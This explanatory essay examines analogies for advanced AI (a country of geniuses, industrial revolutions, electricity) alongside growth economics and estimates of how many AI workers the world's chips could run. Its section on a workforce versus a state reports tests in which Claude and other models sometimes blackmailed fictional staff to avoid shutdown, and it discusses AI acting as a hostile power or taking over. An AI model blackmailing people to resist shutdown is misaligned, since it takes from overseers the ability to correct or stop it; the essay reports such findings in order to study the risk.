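# Comparing advanced AI with populations, industrial revolutions and general-purpose technologies, and the economics of cheap cognitive labour

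## The three comparisons and the economics behind them

Forecasts about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) often rest on a comparison, most commonly with a population, an industrial revolution or a general-purpose technology. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei summed up the AI that his company, Anthropic, expects as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, expects the arrival of AI with the full range of human mental abilities to be "10 times the industrial revolution at 10 times the speed", according to The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says AGI will hit like ten industrial revolutions*. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, compare AI with electricity and expect its effects to be profound but slow.

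These comparisons describe different things. A country of geniuses is a workforce with a certain size, ability and speed. Hassabis's phrase is about how much the whole economy changes, and over how many years. Economists call electricity a general-purpose technology because people use it across the economy, it keeps improving, and it prompts further inventions in the industries that adopt it. Narayanan and Kapoor mostly use the comparison with electricity to make a point about timing.

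All three comparisons could therefore be true at once. A datacentre might run the equivalent of fifty million experts while most firms spend decades working out what to do with them, and the eventual change might still be much larger than the Industrial Revolution. The comparisons conflict only when someone infers one quantity from another, such as a growth rate from a number of workers. That inference requires some economics and some care about what an analogy can establish.

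Matthijs Maas's *AI is Like…* (Institute for Law & AI, 2023), a review of 55 analogies for AI, lists "labor substitute", "fourth industrial revolution" and "the new electricity" separately because they lead to different policy concerns. An official who thinks of AI as a substitute for workers will look to retraining and compensation. One who thinks of it as a new electricity is more likely to ask which industries can use it and how it changes the value of capital relative to labour.

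### How an argument by analogy works

The psychologist Dedre Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, defines an analogy as a similarity of relations, where the same pattern holds within two sets of things whether or not the things themselves look alike. A datacentre looks nothing like a country, but the two might share an arrangement in which many capable workers divide up problems and tackle them in parallel.

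An argument by analogy uses a similarity of this kind to predict something new. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the usual form. A source case resembles a target case in certain known respects and has some further property, so the target case plausibly has that property too, or one like it. The conclusion isn't certain, and sometimes the similarities barely support it. In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid pointed out that the other planets orbit the Sun as Earth does, that they turn on an axis and that several have moons, and he thought it not unreasonable to suppose that they were inhabited too. The similarities were real, but most of them had little to do with whether anything could live there.

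So counting resemblances is not enough. The philosopher Mary Hesse proposed stricter tests in 1966. The known similarities should be causally connected to the property carried over, and the target must not lack anything essential to the source. Physicists once made much progress by treating heat as a fluid, but the analogy failed Hesse's second test when they found that the quantity of heat, unlike the quantity of a fluid, does not stay constant. These tests are probably too strict as general rules. Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with the electricity in his laboratory and predicted that pointed metal rods would attract lightning too, without knowing of any causal link between those properties and the attraction. Which differences are essential also depends on what the analogy is for. A datacentre's lack of hands hardly matters to an argument about how fast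 AI could prove theorems, but it matters a great deal to one about how fast AI could build houses.

For the three comparisons, the parts of the argument are roughly these:

| Comparison | Source case | Property carried over | Difference that might block the transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country of geniuses | A nation of exceptionally able people | What so many people could discover, produce or threaten | AI has no body, and its motives might resemble no human population's |
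| Ten Industrial Revolutions | The Industrial Revolution, over about a century | The scale of the change, with size and speed both ten times greater | Experiments, building work and legislation may not go ten times faster |
| A new electricity | The spread of electric power | A long delay between invention and full effect | A company can release a new AI capability to hundreds of millions of users at once |

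The people who draw the comparisons know about some of these differences. Amodei (2026), in *The Adolescence of Technology*, grants that the population analogy is imperfect because the geniuses could be anything from obedient to "strange and alien in their motivations". Narayanan and Kapoor accept that companies now release new capabilities almost instantly, but reply that people and organisations still change their habits at the old pace. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critique of their view, accepts that the effects of AI may well arrive gradually but argues that this does not show that AI is continuous with past technologies. This is a fair point in Hesse's terms, because sharing slow adoption with past technologies does not mean that AI shares their other properties, such as how easily people can control them.

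Some analogies are meant only to show that an idea deserves investigation. Darwin thought that the resemblance between natural selection and the work of animal breeders made his hypothesis probable only in "some very slight degree". Amodei's number of 50 million geniuses is close to this modest use. He asked readers to imagine such a country and to put themselves in the place of a national security adviser who has to assess it. A day after the essay appeared, the headline on Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), *‘Country of geniuses in a data center’*, attributed the brainpower of 50 million Nobel Prize winners to every AI cluster, presenting his supposition as a measurement.

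It is less clear how much the choice of comparison sways people. Maas cites a 2011 experiment in which participants who read about crime as a "beast" leaned towards law-and-order policies, while those who read about it as a "virus" gave more weight to public-health-style measures. A majority in both groups still favoured law and order.

### What it means for an AI to work

*Cognitive labour* is work that consists of thinking, reading, writing, deciding or operating a computer, rather than physical work. An accountant's work is almost entirely cognitive, a plasterer's is mostly physical, and a nurse's combines the two, often within the same minute.

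Language models, the AI systems behind most current products, do cognitive labour by reading and writing *tokens*, units of text of about three quarters of an English word. A developer first trains a model, which is a long and expensive computation. Running the model to do work is called *inference*. An *AI agent* is one running session of a model that carries out a task over many steps using tools such as a web browser or a code editor. Since a model is a file that engineers can copy, one model can run as many agents at once if there are enough chips. For his country, Amodei supposes that the computers that trained the model switch to inference and run millions of copies of it, each at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.

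Figures like these mix a stock with a flow. A stock is an amount at one moment, such as the number of people employed today. A flow is an amount per period, such as the hours they work in a year. A million AI copies running at ten times human speed are a stock of one million, but each hour they do as much work as ten million people. At a hundred times human speed, they do as much as a hundred million. National output is also a flow, so it depends on the work done per period rather than the headcount.

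The political scientist Henry Farrell writes in *The engineer as magus* (Programmable Mutter) that engineers already talk about "compute" as something to turn on and off like a tap, and that if the same became true of intelligence, the result would be "genius-as-a-service". Describing AI agents as a "country" tends to obscure the fact that they run only while someone is willing to pay for the chips, whereas a nation's citizens go on existing when nobody has a job for them.

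### Output, labour and capital

Economists describe what an economy produces as a function of what goes into it. In the simplest widely used version, named after Charles Cobb and Paul Douglas, output *Y* depends on labour *L* (the work people do), capital *K* (machines, buildings, software, chips) and productivity *A*:

*Y* = *A* × *K*^0.4 × *L*^0.6

*Total factor productivity*, the *A* in the formula, covers whatever raises output without more labour or capital, such as a better technique or a better way of organising a factory. Growth accountants cannot observe it directly, so they estimate how much of the growth in output came from extra labour and capital and attribute the rest to growth in *A*. It differs from labour productivity, which is output per hour of work and can rise just because workers have more machines.

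The *marginal product* of an input is the extra output from one more unit of it, with everything else unchanged. Amodei gives the example of an air force, which needs both planes and pilots. Once it runs out of planes, another pilot adds almost nothing. He proposes asking the same question about intelligence, namely how much being smarter helps with a given task, and what limits progress once intelligence is no longer scarce.

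The exponent 0.6 comes from the *labour share*, the fraction of national income that goes to wages. If employers compete for workers, the wage is close to labour's marginal product, which in this formula is 0.6 × *Y*/*L*. Multiplying that by the number of workers gives a total wage bill of 0.6 × *Y*, or 60% of income. Conversely, if wages are 60% of income, 1% more labour should raise output by about 0.6%. This inference is good for small changes in an economy like the present one, but people who write about AI are usually interested in very large changes.

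For large changes, the *elasticity of substitution*, which measures how easily one input can replace another, matters more. For planes and pilots it is close to zero. In the Cobb–Douglas formula it is exactly one, so doubling labour raises output by the same proportion however much labour there already is, and labour's share of income stays constant. When the elasticity is below one, the scarcer input limits output, and the abundant input earns a shrinking share of income. When it is above one, the abundant input can largely replace the scarce one, and its share grows.

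People also easily confuse the level of output with its growth rate. An economy growing at 3% a year doubles in about 23 years, and one growing at 30% a year doubles in under three. A one-off improvement, however large, raises the level of output once, so growth stays high only if something keeps improving.

### Doubling the workforce

If AI agents did as much work as everyone now employed, of the same kinds and to the same standard, they would double the effective workforce. With capital and productivity unchanged, output would rise by a factor of 2 to the power 0.6, or about 1.5.

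Spread over ten years, that gain would add a little over 4 percentage points to annual growth. But it would raise only the level of output, so the extra growth would end once the doubling was complete. Output per effective worker would also fall by about a quarter, because twice as much labour would be sharing the same equipment.

The assumption that AI "doubles the workforce" is more questionable than the arithmetic, which few people in the debate would dispute. The formula treats all labour as interchangeable, but agents supply cognitive labour, so they might double the amount of legal drafting without changing the amount of plumbing. It is also unclear why the number of agents should stop at any particular level. A LessWrong commenter, in the discussion of *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, complains that Amodei seems to hold the AIs at about a million, slightly smarter than the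 smartest humans, for five to ten years, when they could become far more numerous and capable. Amodei partly answers this in a footnote. He thinks AI probably will help to build better AI, but with a smaller effect than people imagine, because each further gain in intelligence is worth less than the last.

The condition that nothing else changes is just as contentious. If investors responded by doubling the capital stock too, output would double. If capital stays fixed and is hard to substitute for labour, the gain is smaller. With an elasticity of substitution of one half, doubling labour multiplies output by only 1.43. The elasticity matters much more for larger increases in labour. A hundred times as much labour gives nearly 16 times the output when the elasticity is one, but when it is one half, output can never exceed 2.5 times its starting level, however many agents are added. We can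 therefore infer very little about growth from a population figure alone, even a correct one.

Productivity might also rise, since some of the new workers could be researchers. Amodei expects this to matter a great deal, and guesses that the most important discoveries in biology, those that give scientists new ways to measure or alter living things, could come ten or more times as often if many more talented people were looking for them. This would raise *A* and might keep raising it, which a one-off doubling of labour cannot do. But he also lists constraints that extra intelligence does little to ease, including the speed of cell growth, missing data, chaotic systems and the law on clinical trials.

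Narayanan and Kapoor would put more weight on how long these changes take. In their experience, the parts of a job that AI speeds up are seldom the *bottlenecks*, the hard-to-replace steps that hold back everything else, because earlier technology has already made much of the possible gain in those parts. The remaining bottleneck is often regulation, or a contest in which extra effort cancels out. If lawyers on both sides of a case can produce twice as many documents, clients may be no better off.

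Amodei and his critics agree about the obstacles more than their slogans suggest, but they differ on whether AI can remove them. Amodei, writing about the five to ten years after powerful AI arrives, expects intelligence to be heavily constrained at first and then to get around more and more of the constraints. Narayanan and Kapoor think many of the limits lie outside AI systems, so improving a system's design cannot remove them. According to Platformer's *AI as Normal Technology, revisited*, they still expect the transformation of society to take decades.

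## A country of geniuses: comparing AI with a national population

"Country of geniuses in a datacenter" is a summary of a longer definition. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, which he published in October 2024, Amodei describes what he calls "powerful AI", a term he prefers to "artificial general intelligence" because he finds that one imprecise and loaded with hype. He has in mind a model with six properties:

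- It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, so it can prove unsolved theorems, write extremely good novels and build difficult software from scratch.
- It can use whatever a person working remotely can use, including text, audio, video, mouse, keyboard and the internet, and it does so more skilfully than the most capable people.
- It can work by itself on a task for hours, days or weeks, asking for clarification as a good employee would.
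- It has no body, but it can operate robots and laboratory equipment through a computer.
- Its developer can use the computers that trained it to run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed unless the physical world or other software holds it up.
- The copies can work separately on unrelated tasks or together as colleagues, perhaps with some groups trained further for particular jobs.

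Amodei based the speed range on the systems of 2024, which he estimated could read a page in a couple of seconds and write one in about 20. The definition mentions only "millions" of copies. He gave the figure of 50 million in January 2026, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, where he supposes that the geniuses appear in about 2027 and are all more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, statesman or technologist. He adds that they would take ten cognitive actions for every one of ours, so the country would do as much thinking as 500 million people working at normal speed.

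Later in 2026, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* described a virtual country of 100 million geniuses, with 10 million each assigned to military strategy, drone manufacture, general scientific work and so on. This figure is also an illustration, so the doubling does not measure progress during the year.

### Earlier versions of the idea

The idea is about thirty years older than the phrase "a country of geniuses". In *If Uploads Come First*, the economist Robin Hanson (1994) asked what would happen if engineers learned to model small parts of the brain, and so could "upload" a person into a computer, before they learned to build human-level AI. He argued that because uploads could be copied quickly and cheaply, their numbers would grow and wages would fall, while total wealth would rise.

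Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016) describes an economy of uploaded human minds, which he calls "ems", short for emulations. Once one em has been trained to do a job and copied a million times, "an army of workers is at your disposal". Most ems run much faster than humans and work most of the time for near-subsistence wages. Whole teams are often copied together, and some copies last only for one short task. Because ems are copies of particular human beings, Hanson could use what social scientists know about people to predict their behaviour. Language models are trained on human writing but are not copies of particular people, so this method does not work for them.

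In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes, 2022), Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimated how many copies of an advanced AI its developer could run. Training a model takes far more computation than running one copy of it, so Karnofsky divided the computation used for training by the computation one copy needs in a year. Using inputs from a forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, and assuming that the first AI able to do roughly any remote job would arrive around 2036, he calculated that the developer could run several hundred million copies for a year with the same resources. That is more than a thousand times the staff of Intel or Google, more than a hundred times the personnel of the US armed forces, and 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population.

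Karnofsky's argument assumes less than Amodei's about the ability of AI systems. His copies have only human-level ability, and he relied on their number alone. He also expected the number to grow, because the copies could earn money to rent more hardware and could research ways to run more copies per chip. In a later interview with 80,000 Hours, he considered tens or hundreds of billions of such systems, which would make up most of the world's population, or at least do most of its thinking.

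The historian Yuval Noah Harari compares AI with a population arriving in existing countries. In The Wall Street Journal's *'Sapiens' Author Yuval Noah Harari on the Promise and Peril of AI*, an interview from June 2025, he described a wave of millions or billions of "AI immigrants" who need no visas and travel at the speed of light. The interview came after Amodei's first essay, so Harari's image parallels Amodei's but was not its source. The usual complaints about human immigrants are that they take jobs, change the culture and may be politically disloyal. In *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity*, a 2026 World Economic Forum session at Davos, Harari argued that all three would definitely be true of AI. He expected AI to be loyal to a corporation or government across the ocean, most probably in China or the United States.

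### A workforce or a state

The phrase "a country of geniuses" can refer to a workforce or to a state that pursues its own goals, and the conclusions people draw from it depend on which they mean.

When Amodei assigns geniuses to drone manufacture ten million at a time, he treats them as a workforce that some government owns or hires. One chapter of his interview with Dwarkesh Patel is about why China and America can't both have a country of geniuses, which also treats the country as a possession. But in Amodei's January essay, an imagined security adviser worries first about what the country itself intends, whether it is hostile, and whether it could dominate the world militarily. The adviser's next worries fall between treating the country as a possession and treating it as an independent power. If the geniuses simply follow instructions, they are "a country of mercenaries" whom terrorists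 might hire, and a dictator or a rogue company might have built the whole country for its own use.

The earlier writers differ in the same way. On Cold Takes, Karnofsky compared AI with a huge population of skilled humans on another planet who were trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet. He asked only whether AI systems could do this, not whether they would want to. Hanson mostly described a workforce, though he also wrote of robots "dominating the world". The economist Bryan Caplan (Econlib, 2016) found this an odd use of the word. He argued that humans would still own the assets and live very well, and that employers would pick docile ems to copy, so the ems would dominate humans no more than rank-and-file workers dominate shareholders.

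Harari answers this kind of reassurance with a legend about early medieval Britain. A king of the Britons hired Anglo-Saxon mercenaries to fight the Picts and the Scots. The mercenaries won, noticed that the country was rich and its people weak and divided, and took it for themselves. Harari told the World Economic Forum that leaders understand human mercenaries might rebel, but it doesn't occur to them that AI could.

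A forecast of what the geniuses would produce only has to assume that they do the work people give them. A forecast that they would act as a hostile power also has to assume that they have aims of their own and that they can act together on those aims, and neither assumption follows from how many of them there are. There is some laboratory evidence for the first. Amodei reports that when Anthropic's testers told its model Claude that it was about to be shut down, it sometimes blackmailed the fictional employees who controlled the shutdown button, and that other companies' models often did the same. He treats this as a reason to take the risk seriously but rejects the argument that AI will inevitably seek power. Whether the copies would act together is harder to say. Customers with opposed interests might rent copies of the same model, as when both sides in a lawsuit use it, and a datacentre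 used this way is more like a temporary-staffing agency than a state. But all the copies have had the same training, so a flaw that surfaced in one might surface in the others at the same time.

### How the datacentre differs from 50 million people

In some respects, a datacentre running 50 million copies of an AI model would be much stronger than a real nation of 50 million exceptionally able adults, even if each copy were only as able as one of those adults.

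The most obvious difference is how the population is created. A nation needs about 25 years to raise and educate each scientist. An AI population grows without any upbringing, so its size depends on the supply of chips and on what customers will pay to run them. A new datacentre can add millions of workers in the week it opens. When the developer trains a better model, it can replace the entire population within days, whereas a nation that improves its schools waits decades for a better-educated workforce. Dependence on datacentres also makes the AI population vulnerable. A power cut can halt it, and a government can limit its size by restricting exports of chips, which Amodei regards as the greatest bottleneck to powerful AI.

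Copying has a further cost, in that identical workers tend to make identical mistakes. A standard formula from statistics shows how much this matters. Suppose that *n* people each estimate something, that their errors are equally large on average, and that the errors of any two of them have a correlation of *ρ*. Averaging all the estimates is then only as good as averaging this many independent ones:

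*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

As *n* grows, this approaches 1/*ρ*. A panel of 50 million is equivalent to about ten independent judges if the correlation is 0.1, and to one judge if it is 1. Human experts also share errors because they read the same textbooks, and copies of a model can give different answers because their instructions differ and their output is partly random. But the correlation is probably higher among copies than among experts. Shared errors do less harm when answers are easy to check, as with a computer program that either runs or fails, though every copy may still overlook the same idea.

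Amodei uses this point against people who hope that many AI systems would keep one another in check. Developers use similar training methods, and most systems might derive from very few base models, so their safeguards could fail together. Hanson was less worried about variety. According to Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, a review of his book, he expected a few hundred to a thousand uploaded people to provide all the variation an em economy needs, with perhaps billions or trillions of copies descending from each. His originals would at least be different people with different upbringings. On matters of judgement, then, the datacentre is weaker than a nation of the same size, and adding copies does little to help.

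Every copy starts with everything the model learned in training, so the one that designs an experiment also knows statistics and patent law. A team of human specialists spends much of its time explaining things to one another, and the AI team can skip most of that. However, what one copy learns during a task does not automatically reach the others. Someone has to write it down for them or train it into the next model. In a nation, each person knows things that nobody else does, such as which supplier delivers late or why the last reorganisation failed. The datacentre would be stronger on anything in the textbooks and weaker, at least at first, on local facts like these.

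The owner of the datacentre can also move workers from one job to another almost at once by changing their instructions. A nation that wants ten million more weapons engineers has to retrain people or wait for students to graduate, which is why wartime mobilisation takes years. This is a large advantage, perhaps the one that matters most to a military planner, but it applies only to the thinking. Ten million of Amodei's geniuses assigned to drone manufacture would still need factories, motors and batteries.

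Extra labour is more useful when it comes from faster workers than from more workers. One worker who thinks ten times as fast has nobody to coordinate with, whereas ten ordinary workers with the same output form 45 pairs who may need to talk. Speed also helps with long chains of reasoning, where each step depends on the previous one and extra people can't work on the steps in parallel. But speed doesn't shorten waiting. If a research project takes 60 days of thinking and 40 days of waiting for cells to grow, it would take 46 days at ten times human speed and just under 41 at a hundred times. A faster population is therefore far stronger than a larger one in mathematics and software, but only moderately stronger in laboratory biology, where it would do better to run many projects at once.

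Nobody pays an AI agent a wage, and it cannot vote, strike or resign. For its owner, this makes an AI population cheaper and more obedient than a real one, but it also removes a check on power. Soldiers may refuse a general's unlawful order, whereas Amodei points out that a fully automated drone army might simply obey it. The lack of pay and rights might also become a weakness if the AI population developed aims of its own, because a government can offer discontented citizens higher pay or a vote, and it isn't clear what it could offer an AI system. Unlike the other differences, this one is partly a matter of law. Harari ended his Davos talk by asking leaders whether they would recognise AI immigrants as legal persons.

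Finally, the geniuses in the datacentre don't have households. In a rich country only about half the population works, so 50 million real workers would normally come with about 50 million children, pensioners and other non-workers. Together they would consume much of what the workers produced, as food, housing and medical care. The AI population consumes electricity and chips. If its output is large relative to that bill, its owner has much more left over to invest or spend on weapons than the government of a real country would. But the AI population is a worse trading partner for its neighbours. Human immigrants spend most of their wages in local shops, which creates work for others, while the earnings from an AI's work go to its owner, who may live abroad.

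### Revenue and national income

Amodei also writes that, if the country of geniuses arrives, it would not be too much of a stretch to imagine AI companies, chipmakers and perhaps application developers taking in about $3 trillion a year. One reader of the essay found this surprisingly small, since it lies between the 2024 gross domestic products (GDP) of Italy (about $2.4 trillion) and France (about $3.2 trillion). The reader added that listed technology companies already have revenues of about $7 trillion a year.

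The revenue looks smaller still when divided among the population. Spread over 50 million geniuses, $3 trillion is $60,000 each. France's roughly 30 million workers produce a little over $100,000 each. On these numbers, someone more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, thinking ten times as fast as a human, would bring in little more than half what the average French worker produces.

GDP counts value added, which is what a firm sells minus what it buys from other firms, whereas revenue counts everything it sells. If an AI company pays a chipmaker $1 billion and recovers it from its customers, the billion appears in both companies' revenue but only once in GDP. The sector's value added would therefore be below $3 trillion, and comparing that with GDP would be slightly less favourable to the country of geniuses.

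Part of the answer is in the essay's own footnote, where Amodei explains how he reached the number. He puts the total value of labour across the economy at $60 trillion a year. A company that supplied a quarter of that labour at a fifth of the human cost would earn:

$60 trillion × 0.25 × 0.20 = $3 trillion

The work would have cost $15 trillion if humans had done it. The company would collect $3 trillion and its customers would keep the other $12 trillion. Measured by the cost of the human work it replaces, the country of geniuses is therefore five times as large as its revenue suggests, or $300,000 per genius. That is a senior professional's salary, but still modest for the people Amodei describes.

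It is also unclear how much of the market the $3 trillion covers. In the main text, it seems to be the revenue of a whole group of industries, but the footnote describes a single company with a 25% share. The two are consistent if human workers keep the other 75%. If rival AI companies supply it at the same price, total AI revenue is $12 trillion. Amodei adds that demand for labour would almost certainly expand at such low prices, which would raise revenue, although competition between similar models could lower revenue by pushing prices well below a fifth of the human cost.

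His growth forecast suggests the same thing as the footnote. He thinks GDP might grow by 10 to 20% a year for a sustained period. At 10%, an economy the size of the United States, about $30 trillion, would add $3 trillion in the first year and be producing nearly $48 trillion a year more after ten years. If AI companies and their suppliers earned only $3 trillion of that, most of the gain would have gone to other people. Alternatively, the sector could soon pass $3 trillion.

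A low revenue figure does not contradict the image of a country of geniuses, because revenue depends on the price that sellers can charge and not on how useful the work is to the buyer. But in the footnote's example, demand for labour stays fixed, so the $12 trillion that customers save comes out of the $15 trillion that workers used to earn. Total output does not rise unless those workers find something else to produce.

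The calculation also prices the geniuses as cheap substitutes for the labour that employers buy today. It leaves out work that no one can do now, such as curing a disease that has no treatment, which is the kind of achievement that led Amodei to use the word "geniuses". Sellers might earn little from such work because competition gave most of its value to users, or because there was less of it than he expects. The revenue would look the same in both cases, but users' own output and health would improve quickly only in the first.

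## Counting AI workers: from chips to full-time equivalents

Amodei's 50 million and 100 million geniuses are illustrations, but several people have tried to calculate how much cognitive labour the world's AI chips could supply. They divide an estimate of what the chips can do by an estimate of what a person can do. Their answers range from about a hundred thousand workers to eight billion. Part of that range comes from which chips they count, and much of the rest from how they estimate what a person can do.

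### Horses, men and energy slaves

James Watt made this sort of conversion to sell steam engines. In the 1780s many of the brewers and millers who might buy one used horses to turn their machinery, and they wanted to know how many horses an engine would replace. Watt estimated that a mill horse pulled with a force of 180 pounds while walking around a circle 24 feet across 144 times an hour, which is about 32,600 foot-pounds of work a minute. He rounded this up to 33,000, which is still the value of one horsepower.

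Horsepower described one horse at one moment. Thomas Savery, who sold an earlier steam pump, had already explained in *The Miner's Friend* (1702) that a pump doing the work of two horses would replace ten or twelve, because a mine had to keep that many to work in shifts. With a correction like Savery's, a brewer could work out how many horses to sell. But horsepower did not help predict how many horses the whole country would need. Britain's horse population kept growing until the early twentieth century, partly because the railways created so much work for carts at either end of the line.

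Robert Owen, who managed the cotton mills at New Lanark in Scotland, converted a whole nation's machinery into an equivalent number of workers. In an 1817 report to a committee on the relief of the poor, he wrote that Britain had come out of the Napoleonic Wars with machinery that did more work than 100 million of the most industrious people, as if its population had grown fifteen or twenty times over. In his *Report to the County of Lanark*, from 1820, he put the new productive power at at least forty times the manual labour of everyone in Great Britain and Ireland. He concluded that this was already enough to saturate the world with wealth.

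Ratios like these were realistic for cotton spinning. Historians estimate that a hand spinner in India needed more than 50,000 hours to spin 100 pounds of cotton, while a worker using the powered machines of the 1790s needed about 300. But machinery had barely changed the supply of other things people needed, such as bread, houses and transport. Economic historians estimate that British output per person rose by well under half between 1770 and 1820. Owen's figures were good evidence that yarn would become very cheap and that hand textile workers would suffer, as many did, but they were far too high as a forecast of national income.

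For Fortune magazine in 1940, the designer Buckminster Fuller calculated how many human labourers could have supplied the energy that each country got from sources other than muscle. He called them "energy slaves" and counted tens of billions, more than half of them in the United States. The count is a fair guide to which countries are industrialised, because rich countries use a lot of energy, but it doesn't show what the energy is worth. A labourer can do about 0.6 kilowatt-hours of physical work in a day. A litre of petrol in a car engine does roughly 2.2, or nearly four days' labour, and a driver in a rich country can buy that litre with a few minutes' wages.

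### One company's chips in 2025

In October 2025 Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in computing, estimated how many "digital workers" OpenAI could run, counting only tasks AI could already do. Epoch tried three ways of measuring the human worker for this comparison.

One way is to compare chips with brains. Epoch estimated that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 480,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, available for inference. Chips that serve many users seldom get near their theoretical speed, so Epoch assumed that they reached 5 to 30% of it, which comes to around 10^25 arithmetic operations a day. A common guess for the human brain is 10^15 operations a second. Since a day has 86,400 seconds, the number of brains is:

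10^25 / (10^15 × 86,400) ≈ 116,000

Epoch rounds this to 100,000 brains working around the clock. The same chips would amount to nearly 350,000 workers on eight-hour days.

The guess about the brain is very uncertain. In a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith leaned towards a range from 10^13 to 10^17 operations a second, which would put the answer between about a thousand brains and more than ten million. The comparison also depends on software that nobody has, because the brain figure is a guess at how much computing a machine would need to match a person if it had the right program. GPT-5, OpenAI's main model at the time, was a different program. Epoch estimates that it needed 100 to 600 billion operations for each token, so with one brain's worth of computing it could have written between 1,700 and 10,000 tokens a second, whereas a person thinks at about eight.

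Epoch therefore preferred to count tokens, and it estimated GPT-5's daily output in two ways. The first was based on hardware, which could produce between 10 and 100 trillion tokens a day. The second was based on usage. ChatGPT probably handled about 4 billion messages a day at 4,000 tokens each, or 16 trillion tokens, and adding a quarter for customers who reach the model through their own software brings the total to 20 trillion. Combining the two estimates gave a median of 19 trillion. For comparison, Google's models reportedly processed 980 trillion tokens in July 2025, or about 32 trillion a day.

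To find the human equivalent, Epoch took a thinking speed of 380 words a minute. Over eight hours that is about 182,000 words, or 240,000 tokens, and:

19 trillion / 240,000 ≈ 80 million workers

This calculation assumes that one GPT-5 token is equivalent to one token of human thought, which Epoch doubted. To translate a text, GPT-5 uses far fewer tokens than a person's thinking time would suggest, while on programming tasks it uses far more.

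Agents make token counts even harder to interpret. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode*, more than 85% of the tokens that agents use on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, are repeated text that the model has already processed. Dividing that traffic by human thinking speed would overstate the amount of new thinking more than sixfold.

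Epoch's other method avoids the problem by starting from the task. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, gives software tasks to people and models and records how long the people take. On a task that takes a programmer an hour, GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens. A person thinking at 380 words a minute would use about 30,000 tokens in an hour, so GPT-5 needed roughly 3 to 33 times as many. At GPT-5's rate, an eight-hour day of human work takes 800,000 to 8 million tokens, and 19 trillion tokens a day could do the work of 2.4 million to 24 million people.

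Epoch combined thinking speed and task length to get a median of 7 million workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. The median is close to the middle of the task-length range, so the 80 million figure seems to have had little influence on it. The top of the interval is about 750 times the bottom, but the estimate is still informative. Seven million is more than three times the staff of the world's largest employer and hundreds of times the roughly 10,000 people who worked at the leading AI developers, but only about 1/500 of the world's workforce. Epoch concluded that this many workers could not cause explosive growth across the whole economy, even if they could do everything people do, though they might speed up AI research considerably.

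*Compute as People*, by the blogger Milkweed, used the task method with money instead of tokens. In METR's tests, about $80 of computing at the prices developers charge seemed to do 13 hours of human work, or about $6 an hour. That amount would rent an H100 for about half an hour, so each H100 could do two hours of expert work per hour on tasks that models could already solve. Nvidia's customers had about 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2024, which could do the work of 8 million people, or a little under 1% of the world's roughly one billion knowledge workers.

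Milkweed left out Savery's correction for working hours. The chips do 8 million hours of work every hour, all week, but a person works only about 40 of the week's 168 hours, so the chips match some 34 million full-time workers, or about 3%. Milkweed also expected the cost of inference to fall at least tenfold each year, which would raise the 1% to 10% in 2026 and 100% in 2027. These projections depend much more on that rate than on the starting point.

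### Agents per chip

By 2026, engineers were measuring directly how many agents a chip can run at once. The testing company Artificial Analysis does this with AA-AgentPerf, a benchmark that replays recorded sessions of agents writing code, alternating between thinking and using tools. The benchmark sets targets for how soon each agent's reply must start and how fast the text must then arrive. The score is the number of agents the system can serve within those targets, which testers then divide by the number of chips or by the power they draw. According to the *AA-AgentPerf Methodology*, testers discard readings from before all the agents have been active for 30 seconds, and they measure the power the chips use under load rather than relying on the manufacturer's rating.

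The results vary widely between chips. With the open model DeepSeek V4 Pro, Nvidia's GB300 chip ran 57.5 agents at once and its older H200 only 1.4, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper*. Nvidia attributes the improvement partly to a design that links 72 chips to share the work. The results also depend on the targets, because a chip that can barely reach the required speed will score close to zero even if it could serve many slower agents.

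Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, a study for Epoch, estimated how many agents the world could run within about two years, based on how many each chip could run. They started with the chip's memory. To write each token, a chip has to read the model's parameters and a stored record of the session so far, both held in *high-bandwidth memory*, fast memory mounted next to the processor. An agent that has worked for hours has a long record, so its chip often reaches the limits of its memory before the limits of its arithmetic. Memory makers also can't keep up with demand, which limits how many AI chips Nvidia and its competitors can build.

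Li and Bye estimated how many chips like the GB300 could be equipped with the high-bandwidth memory that manufacturers should ship from 2025 to 2027. They multiplied that number by the agents each chip can run and got 33 million to 171 million simultaneous agents using the most capable models. They then applied the same correction for hours. An agent that never stops works 168 hours a week, 4.2 times a 40-hour week, so those agents could work as many hours as roughly 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. For comparison, the United States has about 100 million knowledge workers.

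The same hardware could support about 1.9 billion agents running DeepSeek V4 Pro, which needs less compute, and they would work the hours of 8 billion full-time employees. If Li and Bye used the benchmark's 57.5 agents per chip, that implies about 33 million GB300-equivalents, and the frontier estimate works out to between one and about five agents per chip. The choice of model therefore changes the answer by a factor of 11 to 58, which is more than any uncertainty about how many chips factories will ship, so a very large AI population would probably consist mostly of weaker models.

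The headline numbers from these studies look like a steep rise over time, but they count different things:

| Estimate | Chips counted | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milkweed | Nvidia's total at the end of 2024 | Models that METR had tested | 8 million workers at any moment |
| Epoch AI | OpenAI's inference chips in 2025 | GPT-5 | 7 million workers (400,000 to 300 million) |
| Li and Bye | World supply from 2025 to 2027 | Most capable models of 2026 | 140 to 700 million full-time equivalents |
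| Li and Bye | World supply from 2025 to 2027 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 billion full-time equivalents |

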